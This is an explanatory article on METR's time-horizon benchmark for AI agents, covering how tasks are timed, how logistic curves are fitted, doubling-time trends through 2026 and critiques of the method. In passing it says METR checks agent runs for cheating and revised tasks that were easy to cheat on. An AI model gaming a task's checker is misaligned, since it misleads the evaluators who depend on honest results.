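The tasks in METR's first two sets, TH1.0 and TH1.1, come from three collections. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, RE-Bench has a few long problems in machine-learning research, and the third collection has very short software tasks. Each task is self-contained, and a program checks the result. This makes the comparison between people and agents fair, but it excludes much of people's everyday work.

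METR also requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Without this rule, anyone could give a model a thousand-hour horizon by joining easy tasks together.

METR times contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can.

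These contractors know their field but have never seen the project, so METR compares them to new hires. Suppose an engineer who has maintained a payment system for years can fix a fault in it in 20 minutes. An equally skilled contractor might need two hours, mostly to learn how the system works. METR's two-hour tasks resemble the contractor's job, so an agent that completes one may have done work that would take the experienced engineer only 20 minutes.

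For most tasks, the human completion time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. This gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people finish in 1, 1 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 3 hours 20 minutes. The geometric mean also suits the next step, which works with ratios of times.

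Long tasks are expensive to time. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, only five have measured human times, and METR uses estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that these times affect the horizons much more than they affect the growth rate.

### Running the model

METR first runs the model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool that doesn't start. It then scores the model on a separate, larger test set, to avoid tailoring the setup to the tasks that count towards the score.

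The agent attempts each test task six times, starting from scratch each time, within a limit on tokens and time. That comes to roughly a thousand runs, which would take about a day if nothing broke. METR then looks for cheating and checks that the token limit was high enough.

Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and a model that can do one can often do the others. To keep large families from dominating the result, Kwa and colleagues weighted each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size. Nine variants of the same task therefore count as much as three unrelated tasks.

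### The curve

METR now has a human completion time, a weight and a success rate for every task. It fits a logistic curve, choosing the one that best accounts for the successes and failures:

success probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the human completion time, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the difference in the brackets is zero, so exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. The probability approaches 1 for shorter tasks and 0 for longer ones, and b determines how quickly.

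Because the formula uses logarithms, only ratios of task times matter. Going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task reduces the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor as going from eight hours to sixteen. This assumption fails in places. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that difficulty for models hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks.

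GPT-5 makes a convenient example. When OpenAI released it in August 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as reported by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points are enough to recover the slope. At 80% success, the odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, so b times the distance between the two horizons must equal the natural logarithm of 4:

b = ln 4 ÷ log2(137 ÷ 25) = 1.386 ÷ 2.454 ≈ 0.57

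With this slope, GPT-5's odds of success fall by about 43% whenever the length of the task doubles. An eight-hour task takes 480 minutes, which is 1.81 doublings above the horizon. The predicted success rate is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + exp(0.565 × 1.81)), or about 26%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Human completion time | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
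| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A model's success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a horizon of just over two hours should fail about a third of one-hour tasks and still complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many users need a model that succeeds far more than half the time, and the formula gives a horizon for any success rate. For 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, and ln 99 ÷ 0.565 is 8.1. GPT-5's 99% horizon is therefore 137 minutes halved 8.1 times, or about half a minute.

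METR does not publish 99% horizons, because a small change in the inputs produces a large change in the result. If GPT-5's 80% horizon had been 20 minutes instead of 25, its 99% horizon would be 14 seconds. With an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, it would be 54 seconds. To measure the 99% horizon directly, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and it is hard to design such tasks and time people on them reliably. Faulty tasks would also matter much more, because if 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 98% of the time.

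METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which grows at a similar rate to the 50% one. Under the formula, if two models have the same slope, the ratio between their 80% horizons equals the ratio between their 50% horizons. GPT-5 raised the best 50% horizon from 110 minutes to 137 and the best 80% horizon from 20 minutes to 25, both increases of about a quarter. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, models will reach those rates on tasks of a given length a fairly constant time after they reach 50%. With GPT-5's slope, the 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long as the 80% horizon, a gap of about two and a half doublings, or nine months at the current pace.

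### What an even chance hides

A 50% success rate could mean that the model has an even chance on every task, or that it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half. Six runs per task are enough to tell these cases apart. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each attempt, all six runs would give the same result on only about 3% of tasks. This happened on about two thirds of the tasks near its horizon, with GPT-5 always solving one third and never solving another third.

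Whether the agent completes a particular two-hour task therefore depends mostly on which task it is. Running the agent again will help with the third of tasks that GPT-5 completes only sometimes, if the user can recognize a correct result, but it won't help with the third that GPT-5 always fails. The time horizon doesn't show which tasks those are.

The mixture also matters in the lower part of the curve, where GPT-5's predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks is 26%. GPT-5 can probably do some of those tasks almost every time. A company whose long tasks are of that kind could get much more out of the model than the horizon suggests, while a company with different long tasks could get nothing.

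### From TH1.0 to TH1.1

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year, which is about 3.3 for a seven-month doubling time.

By the time GPT-5 appeared, time horizons were already growing faster than their historical rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The 2025 estimate covers only eight months, so one or two strong models could change it a great deal.

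In January 2026, METR replaced TH1.0 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because the description was confusing or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows some of METR's results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

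| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

None of these models had changed. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by more than an hour mainly because METR tested it on a somewhat different set of tasks, and partly because results vary randomly between runs. METR had also switched to new testing software, but that had little effect. On the new tasks, it measured o3's time horizon at 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

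The longer tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimated horizon with TH1.0 and 2.3 times with TH1.1. METR still calls the intervals very wide.

The horizons of older models mostly fell and those of newer ones rose, which made the trend steeper. On TH1.0, GPT-5's horizon was 26 times that of the first GPT-4, or 4.7 doublings in the 29 months between their releases. That is one doubling every six months or so. On TH1.1, the same two models are 61 times apart, which makes 5.9 doublings, or one roughly every five months. METR's fits to all the leading models show the same shift:

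| Models released | Doubling time, TH1.0 | Doubling time, TH1.1 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold on both |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 10-fold and 17-fold |

METR did not rerun the oldest models on TH1.1, so the doubling time for 2019 onwards is based on a mix of old and new estimates. It is closer to six and a half months than to the seven METR quotes.

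Growth is faster in TH1.1 partly because the tasks changed, which shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. But even on TH1.0, horizons grew much faster after the start of 2024 than over the whole period, so most of the acceleration does not depend on the new tasks. The exact rate is less certain. For models since 2023, METR's interval for the doubling time on TH1.1 is 107 to 161 days, equivalent to about a 5-fold to 11-fold increase per year.

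### TH2 and the week-long task

TH1.1 became too easy almost immediately. It contained 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. The model always failed only the other five, so METR had little evidence of where the model's limit was.

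TH2, the task set in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, has much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, some that are more open-ended. METR aimed the update at abilities that matter for AI research.

Across TH1.1 and TH2, the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year. Faisal reports a horizon of one work week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours, it is 7.5 times the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released about ten months earlier. That is 2.9 doublings, or one every three and a half months, which is consistent with the 3.6-month figure.

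METR's headline figure in March 2025 was a doubling every seven months. Some coverage, including Newsroom America's, says that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the rate since 2023 on TH1.1. Readers who compare 3.6 months with four instead of seven will miss most of the change.

### How well the trend predicted 2026

A trend is useful for forecasting if extending it predicts later results fairly closely. Cotra published such a forecast on January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

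By March 5, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February, half the forecast for December. Although the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of 2026.

The forecast used the long-run trend with a modest adjustment. Other rates were available by the end of January, and they would have given very different answers. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025, they imply:

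| Doubling time | Horizon in September 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (long-run trend) | 14 hours | 19 hours |
| 131 days (TH1.1, since 2023) | 27 hours | 43 hours |
| 89 days (TH1.1, since 2024) | 57 hours | 120 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours in September falls between the forecasts from the two faster growth rates. The forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of almost three, while the other two were each off by a factor of about one and a half. This is only one test, and the starting point was uncertain, since Opus 4.5's interval covers a fourfold range. METR also measured the two models with different sets of tasks. Still, assuming steady exponential growth at the recent rate would have produced a good forecast.

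Astra's result also reaches the top of Cotra's January range for the year, with more than three months left. The March guess may turn out slightly too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the current rate, which would be early 2027.

Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. That could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours.

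### Exponential growth or something faster

METR extends the trend exponentially, which means that every doubling takes equally long. Its reason is that an exponential curve fitted the data for models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

Many forecasters expect AI progress to follow an S-shaped curve and eventually level off. METR does not fit such a curve because time horizons have shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to estimate one, but progress could still level off.

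If growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The first three doublings would take 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92 months, and infinitely many would fit into 36 months. The horizon would therefore pass any given task length within those three years, although nobody expects it to become infinite.

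Over the next couple of years, the forecast depends more on the doubling time chosen than on whether growth accelerates mildly. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 5.6 doublings beyond Astra's 40-hour horizon. At a steady seven months per doubling, the horizon would reach one working year around the start of 2030. At a steady 3.6 months, it would do so in spring 2028. If doublings started at 3.6 months and each took 10% less time than the last, it would get there in early 2028, about four months sooner than at the steady 3.6-month rate.

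The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to less than four, which is one argument for expecting further acceleration, though a trend can also steepen once and then stay straight. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the release of TH1.1, predicted that the rate of about 10-fold per year would slow in 2026 or 2027. It links the faster growth to reinforcement learning, whose share of spending on computing power had been small. A company can increase a small share quickly, but once reinforcement learning takes up much of the budget, spending on it can grow only about as fast as the budget. METR's November figure, also about 10-fold per year, shows no slowdown so far.

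Cotra's March post gives a second argument, that longer tasks tend to be easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, because each step depends on everything the programmer has just seen. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide. A month-long software project often goes faster if several people work on separate parts, and projects that take years of labor nearly always consist of smaller pieces. Long projects may therefore be like METR's thousand mathematics problems. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents dividing the work and others carrying it out. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a comparable jump in ability.

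Cotra doubts that this will work completely. People on large projects benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. A mathematician's struggle with one conjecture for a year may also be a real year-long task. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that a team can split up would then count as shorter, and the horizon would probably rise more slowly.

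The third argument is that AI now speeds up AI research. In early November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become:

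1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Better methods require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, the amount of research work must rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate is ten times.

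Anthropic's staff informally estimate that they get about 12 times as much done with the company's internal models. If better models speed up research further, and faster research produces better models sooner, each doubling should take less time than the last. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR's study led some forecasters to expect faster progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of that scenario. All of them now expect that a company in 2027 will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Before the study, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress gave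 this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

The evidence for this feedback loop comes mainly from inside one company, and the public can't examine most of it. METR says it had to leave out the majority of the evidence it found most informative. It gave a wide range for the speedup, from 1.3 to 3 times. It also measured progress with a capability index, and doubling progress on an index need not halve the horizon's doubling time.

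Time horizons do not yet show the loop. The horizon doubled about every three and a half months between Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, a period almost entirely within the year that METR studied. METR's doubling time for models released from 2024 until late 2025 was 89 days, or just under three months, so growth has been roughly steady since 2024, after an earlier change of pace. But Astra is OpenAI's model, and Anthropic's fastest progress may be in models it has not released.

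Faster-than-exponential forecasts have also failed before. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the curve in AI 2027 had an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had just reached 25 minutes. Naam makes a similar objection using data from OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, the length of OpenAI's in-house tasks that models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend predicted.

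Part of the gap that Naam finds may come from the comparison itself. Naam's reconstruction from index scores gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. If Astra's curve has the same slope as GPT-5's, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours. The index-based figure would then be almost four times too high, which would explain some of the difference in level but not the slower growth.

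The next few models should help settle whether AI-driven research is compounding as Cotra describes. If it is, the time horizon should soon double in clearly less than three months, and keep doing so on tasks long enough to measure it.

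## How much time horizons depend on tasks, human timings and curve fitting

TH1.1 has very few tasks long enough to test the strongest models. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The top of that interval is almost twice the length of the longest task, so it is an extrapolation from the fitted curve rather than a measurement of the model on tasks that long.

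### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the model mostly passes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that if the model also passes most of the longest tasks, the data no longer put an upper limit on the horizon, and the confidence interval widens.

METR calculates each interval by drawing task families at random with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. It refits the curve to every redraw, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results. If METR redrew tasks individually instead, a redraw would contain five tasks of 16 hours or more on average, but about one in eight would contain two or fewer, and about one in eight would contain eight or more. Depending on which long tasks are drawn, the curve can cross 50% at a few hours or at several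 days.

METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was then about 14.5 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed it to eight hours or 20 hours.

In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR checked whether public tasks were inflating its results. The descriptions and solutions of 34 TH1.1 tasks are public. Leaving these tasks out changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

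Nearly all of that difference comes from the five machine-learning research problems in RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at most half of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in its simple checks. The RE-Bench problems require optimization, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 is especially good at that. Both horizons are therefore defensible, and the choice between them depends on how much optimization work a task set should contain.

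Kinniment and colleagues added far longer tasks to TH2, which removes the old ceiling, but those tasks are still hard to time. Faisal reports that most of the human completion times in TH2 are estimates. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so timing one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks off work to do it.

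Estimates are also less accurate than measurements. When METR estimated how long tasks would take before timing anyone, 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the time it later measured. So a task that METR estimates at 40 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 10 to 160 hours.

### Claude Opus 4.6 under different methods

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. On March 3, 2026, less than two weeks later, it corrected a mistake in its software, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

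The mistake was in the regularization, a penalty added to a fit to discourage extreme results. METR's penalty grew with the square of the curve's slope, so every curve came out slightly flatter than the data alone implied. Most of METR's tasks are much shorter than Opus 4.6's horizon, and the curve has to match the model's high success rate on those. A flatter curve therefore falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the horizon. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at too short a task length. The penalty had therefore made growth look a little faster than it was. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

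A related problem remains because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, which even strong models occasionally fail. A failure where the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success counts against the fit about as much as ten failures on tasks with an even chance. Such failures therefore flatten the fitted curve, which again raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

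METR tested how much this matters by refitting Opus 4.6's curve as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. But its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

Conversely, a model's 80% horizon may drop when the model improves on very hard tasks, because the improvement makes its curve flatter. Thomas Kwa explains in METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) that the formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. The 80% horizon is therefore not an independent measurement of reliability.

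METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the curve, including some that assume no particular formula. It compared them by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model made the best predictions. METR's usual method estimates a separate slope for each model, which evidently adds more noise than information.

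The table shows what Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would be under several of these choices. The figure for a shared slope follows from the percentages METR gives.

| Method | Horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published estimate | 14.5 hours |
| After the regularization fix | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes treated as passed | 9 hours |
| One slope shared by all models | 8.4 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
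| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

All rows except the first start from the corrected fit. Every figure in the table is within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, although METR tried two other combinations that gave results just below it, at 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes. Most of the alternatives give less than 12 hours. Considering only the choice of how to analyze METR's data, 12 hours is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, and little supports the upper half of the interval.

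### Why the step from 3 to 30 minutes is easier

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians William Fithian and Drew Nguyen tested this in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how able the test takers are and how hard the questions are from the same set of answers. In simplified form, their model is:

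log-odds of success = ability of the model − slope × difficulty of the task

difficulty of the task = f(human time) + deviation of its family + its own deviation

Here f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method in effect makes f a straight line when human time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Fithian and Nguyen instead made f a spline, a smooth curve built from shorter pieces, and fitted its shape to the data. They required only that longer tasks not be easier on average.

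The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A typical 30-minute task is barely harder for models than a 3-minute one, while a 5-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

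Fithian and Nguyen don't say why the curve is flat there, but METR's recordings of its testers suggest a possible reason. Transformer reports that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A "10-minute" task might therefore contain only three or four minutes of work on the problem.

The new method also predicted results better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of Fithian and Nguyen's scoring measures. They repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families, fitted their statistical model to the rest and predicted the missing results. Much of the gain came from six AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the fitted curves were nearly the same for the strongest models. Their method therefore changes estimates of how AI models improved in 2023 and 2024 more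 than it changes estimates of recent horizons.

The analysis does not undermine METR's finding that horizons have grown exponentially, and Fithian and Nguyen say they do not challenge it. Neither METR's fits nor the new ones use the models' release dates, so the method does not build in the straight line on the chart. But Fithian and Nguyen do dispute that a steady doubling time means steady improvement. The horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and most of that elevenfold increase came over a range of task lengths where longer tasks were barely harder.

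However, when Fithian and Nguyen plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled the axis, the points almost exactly matched METR's chart (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR fits a straight line across the whole range of tasks, so the flat stretch has little effect on a model's position on the chart. The chart in effect shows ability, labelled in minutes and hours, and the labels are least accurate in the flat stretch.

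Ability has therefore grown fairly steadily on this scale, where each extra unit multiplies a model's odds of success on every task by the same factor. This version of the claim about exponential progress is easier to defend. But Lewis's objection still applies, because equal changes in the odds on METR's tasks don't necessarily mean equal changes in how capable a model is.

Nobody knows what f looks like beyond 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen warn that it could be flat or steep there too. If week-long tasks were hardly harder for models than day-long ones, the horizon could rise sharply after a modest improvement. If they were much harder, steady improvement would look like a slowdown. METR's usual straight-line fit would not reveal a flat or steep stretch.

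Their analysis also shows that METR would gain more from new tasks than from more runs of the same tasks, because each run after the first few adds little information. When a model attempted the same task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. METR's fit treats the attempts as independent, which predicts only about 60%.

### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats every human completion time as exact, although 29% of the times in TH1.1 come from experts' judgment instead of valid measurements. Its confidence intervals therefore leave out any error in the times. ErnestScribbler, in the reanalysis from November 2026, carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and the growth rate:

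- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. Independent errors largely cancel out, since METR times some tasks too long and others too short.
- A shared error does not cancel out. If all the times were off by as much as individual testers typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would put GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours anywhere between 17 and 92.
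- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time is more stable because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is half as long too, but the time between doublings stays the same.

METR averages only the times of successful attempts. If someone gives up after six hours, one could conclude that the task takes that person more than six hours. Counting such attempts would raise the task's estimated length, and with it the horizons of models that pass the task. Whether they should count depends on why people failed. Kwa's reason for leaving them out is that testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. If so, the proper correction is probably smaller than ErnestScribbler's 28 to 47%.

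Independent errors in the task times can still distort the horizons of the strongest models. Suppose METR times many tasks that really take four hours. By chance, a few will come out at ten or twelve hours and join the small group of long tasks. A model can pass these mistimed tasks more easily than their recorded lengths suggest. METR estimated the effect by adding more random error to the times, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no error. The adjustment lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. METR has little confidence in the exact size of the adjustment. When it added about as much error as the data already contain, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled.

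A simpler check was to treat every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. The high figures therefore don't come from a few long tasks whose lengths were wildly overestimated.

ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might change the doubling time. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger testers, who would finish them faster than the people who timed the easy tasks would have. The long tasks would then look too short, and the true growth would be faster than measured. The TH1.1 horizons of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are 6.5 doublings apart, or one every 5.0 months. If the testers on the longest tasks were twice as fast as the others, there would be 7.5 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

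### "Against the METR graph" and METR's answers

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, in Transformer, is the harshest published criticism and argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's benchmark. METR did not comment before publication, but Kwa's note and METR's later analyses address most of the article's points.

Witkin's first objection, which METR largely accepts, is that the tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. METR listed these differences in its original paper and rated each task for "messiness". No model tested at the time succeeded on more than 30% of attempts at the messier half. Kwa accepts that benchmark tasks give up some realism for variety and lower cost. He adds that developers can train models on any kind of task that a program can score,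 so results on such tasks tend to overstate performance in real work.

The objection to the human testers is more serious, because their times set the scale of the chart. METR recruited them mainly through its staff's professional networks. For HCAST, the largest collection of tasks, 140 people made 563 attempts. The original time-horizon paper used 286 successful attempts at 97 of these tasks, or about three per task. So few attempts give a noisy estimate of how long a task typically takes. In METR's later analysis, about 80% of single attempts are within a factor of three of a task's typical time, and averaging three attempts would narrow that to a factor of about 1.8.

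Witkin argues that METR's testers had a reason to work slowly because they were paid by the hour, at $50 to $100. But they also got bonuses, which make this less clear. A tester who succeeded got a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time spent on the task, and the fastest tester also got the full rate times that average. Suppose the rate is $80 and the average is four hours. An extra hour of work earns $80 and being the fastest earns $320, so working the extra hour raises expected pay only if it lowers the chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. It also lowers earnings per hour, from $120 for four hours of work to $112 for five without the speed bonus, which matters to anyone who could start another task. Hourly pay may have lengthened the times somewhat, but this scheme gives no reason to expect a large effect.

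Witkin's strongest evidence comes from problems in METR's own code. The METR engineers who maintained that code solved the problems 5 to 18 times as fast as the outside testers did. METR does not dispute the gap, and says on its own page that its times probably overestimate how long experts take. It argues that the right comparison is with a new hire, who knows the project no better than an agent does. But if a company wants to know how much of its experienced engineers' time an agent would save, a five-hour horizon could mean an hour or less of their work.

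Contamination is also a risk. Witkin could check 35 of the original task families and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten consisted of public tasks without public solutions. METR partly addressed this risk by removing public tasks, which hardly changed most models' 50% horizons. But it removed only the tasks it had counted as public, and Witkin counted more broadly.

METR's defenders often say that even if the times are wrong, the growth rate is right. Witkin replies that the errors may depend on the length of the task. Specialists might save little time on a five-minute task and a great deal on a ten-hour one. If so, using specialists as testers would reduce the measured times for long tasks more than for short ones, and the doubling time would be longer. (The bias ErnestScribbler suggests, which is untested, would have the opposite effect.) Witkin is also unimpressed by similar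 trends on other benchmarks, writing in a Transformer comment that many of those use guessed human times and that developers tune their models for all of them.

Kwa replies that the range of horizons is too large for such errors to matter much. Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to five hours for Opus 4.5, a factor of nearly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR's times were correct for the shortest tasks but increasingly exaggerated for longer ones, reaching five times the right value at the top, correcting them would remove 2.3 of the 13 doublings and lengthen the doubling time from 7 months to 8.5. If the exaggeration reached 18 times, the largest gap between the testers and METR's engineers, the doubling time would be about 10 months. Growth would be slower but still exponential, so Witkin's objections do not justify dismissing the long-run trend.

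### How firm the level, the ranking and the growth rate are

The level is the least reliable of the three. For the strongest models, a horizon could easily be off by a factor of two or three, even as a measure of how long outside contractors take on tasks like METR's. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace, so a forecaster who relies on the level will get dates wrong by only months. But the level is too unreliable for deciding whether to give an agent a two-day job.

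The ranking of models is more reliable, because METR tests them on largely the same tasks and an unusually easy set helps all of them. Seven models in METR's published comparison have horizons on both TH1.0 and TH1.1, and their order is the same on both. The choice of curve also seems to have little effect on the ranking. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming problems and found that a logistic curve and an exponential one closely agreed on the order of the models.

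The size of a lead is much less certain than its direction. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on TH1.0 but only 1.5 times as long on TH1.1. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes on TH1.0, compared with 5.4 for the original GPT-4, but on TH1.1 the two were nearly tied at 3.6 and 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours was about twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but most of this lead disappears without the public tasks. Kwa thinks it matters little whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

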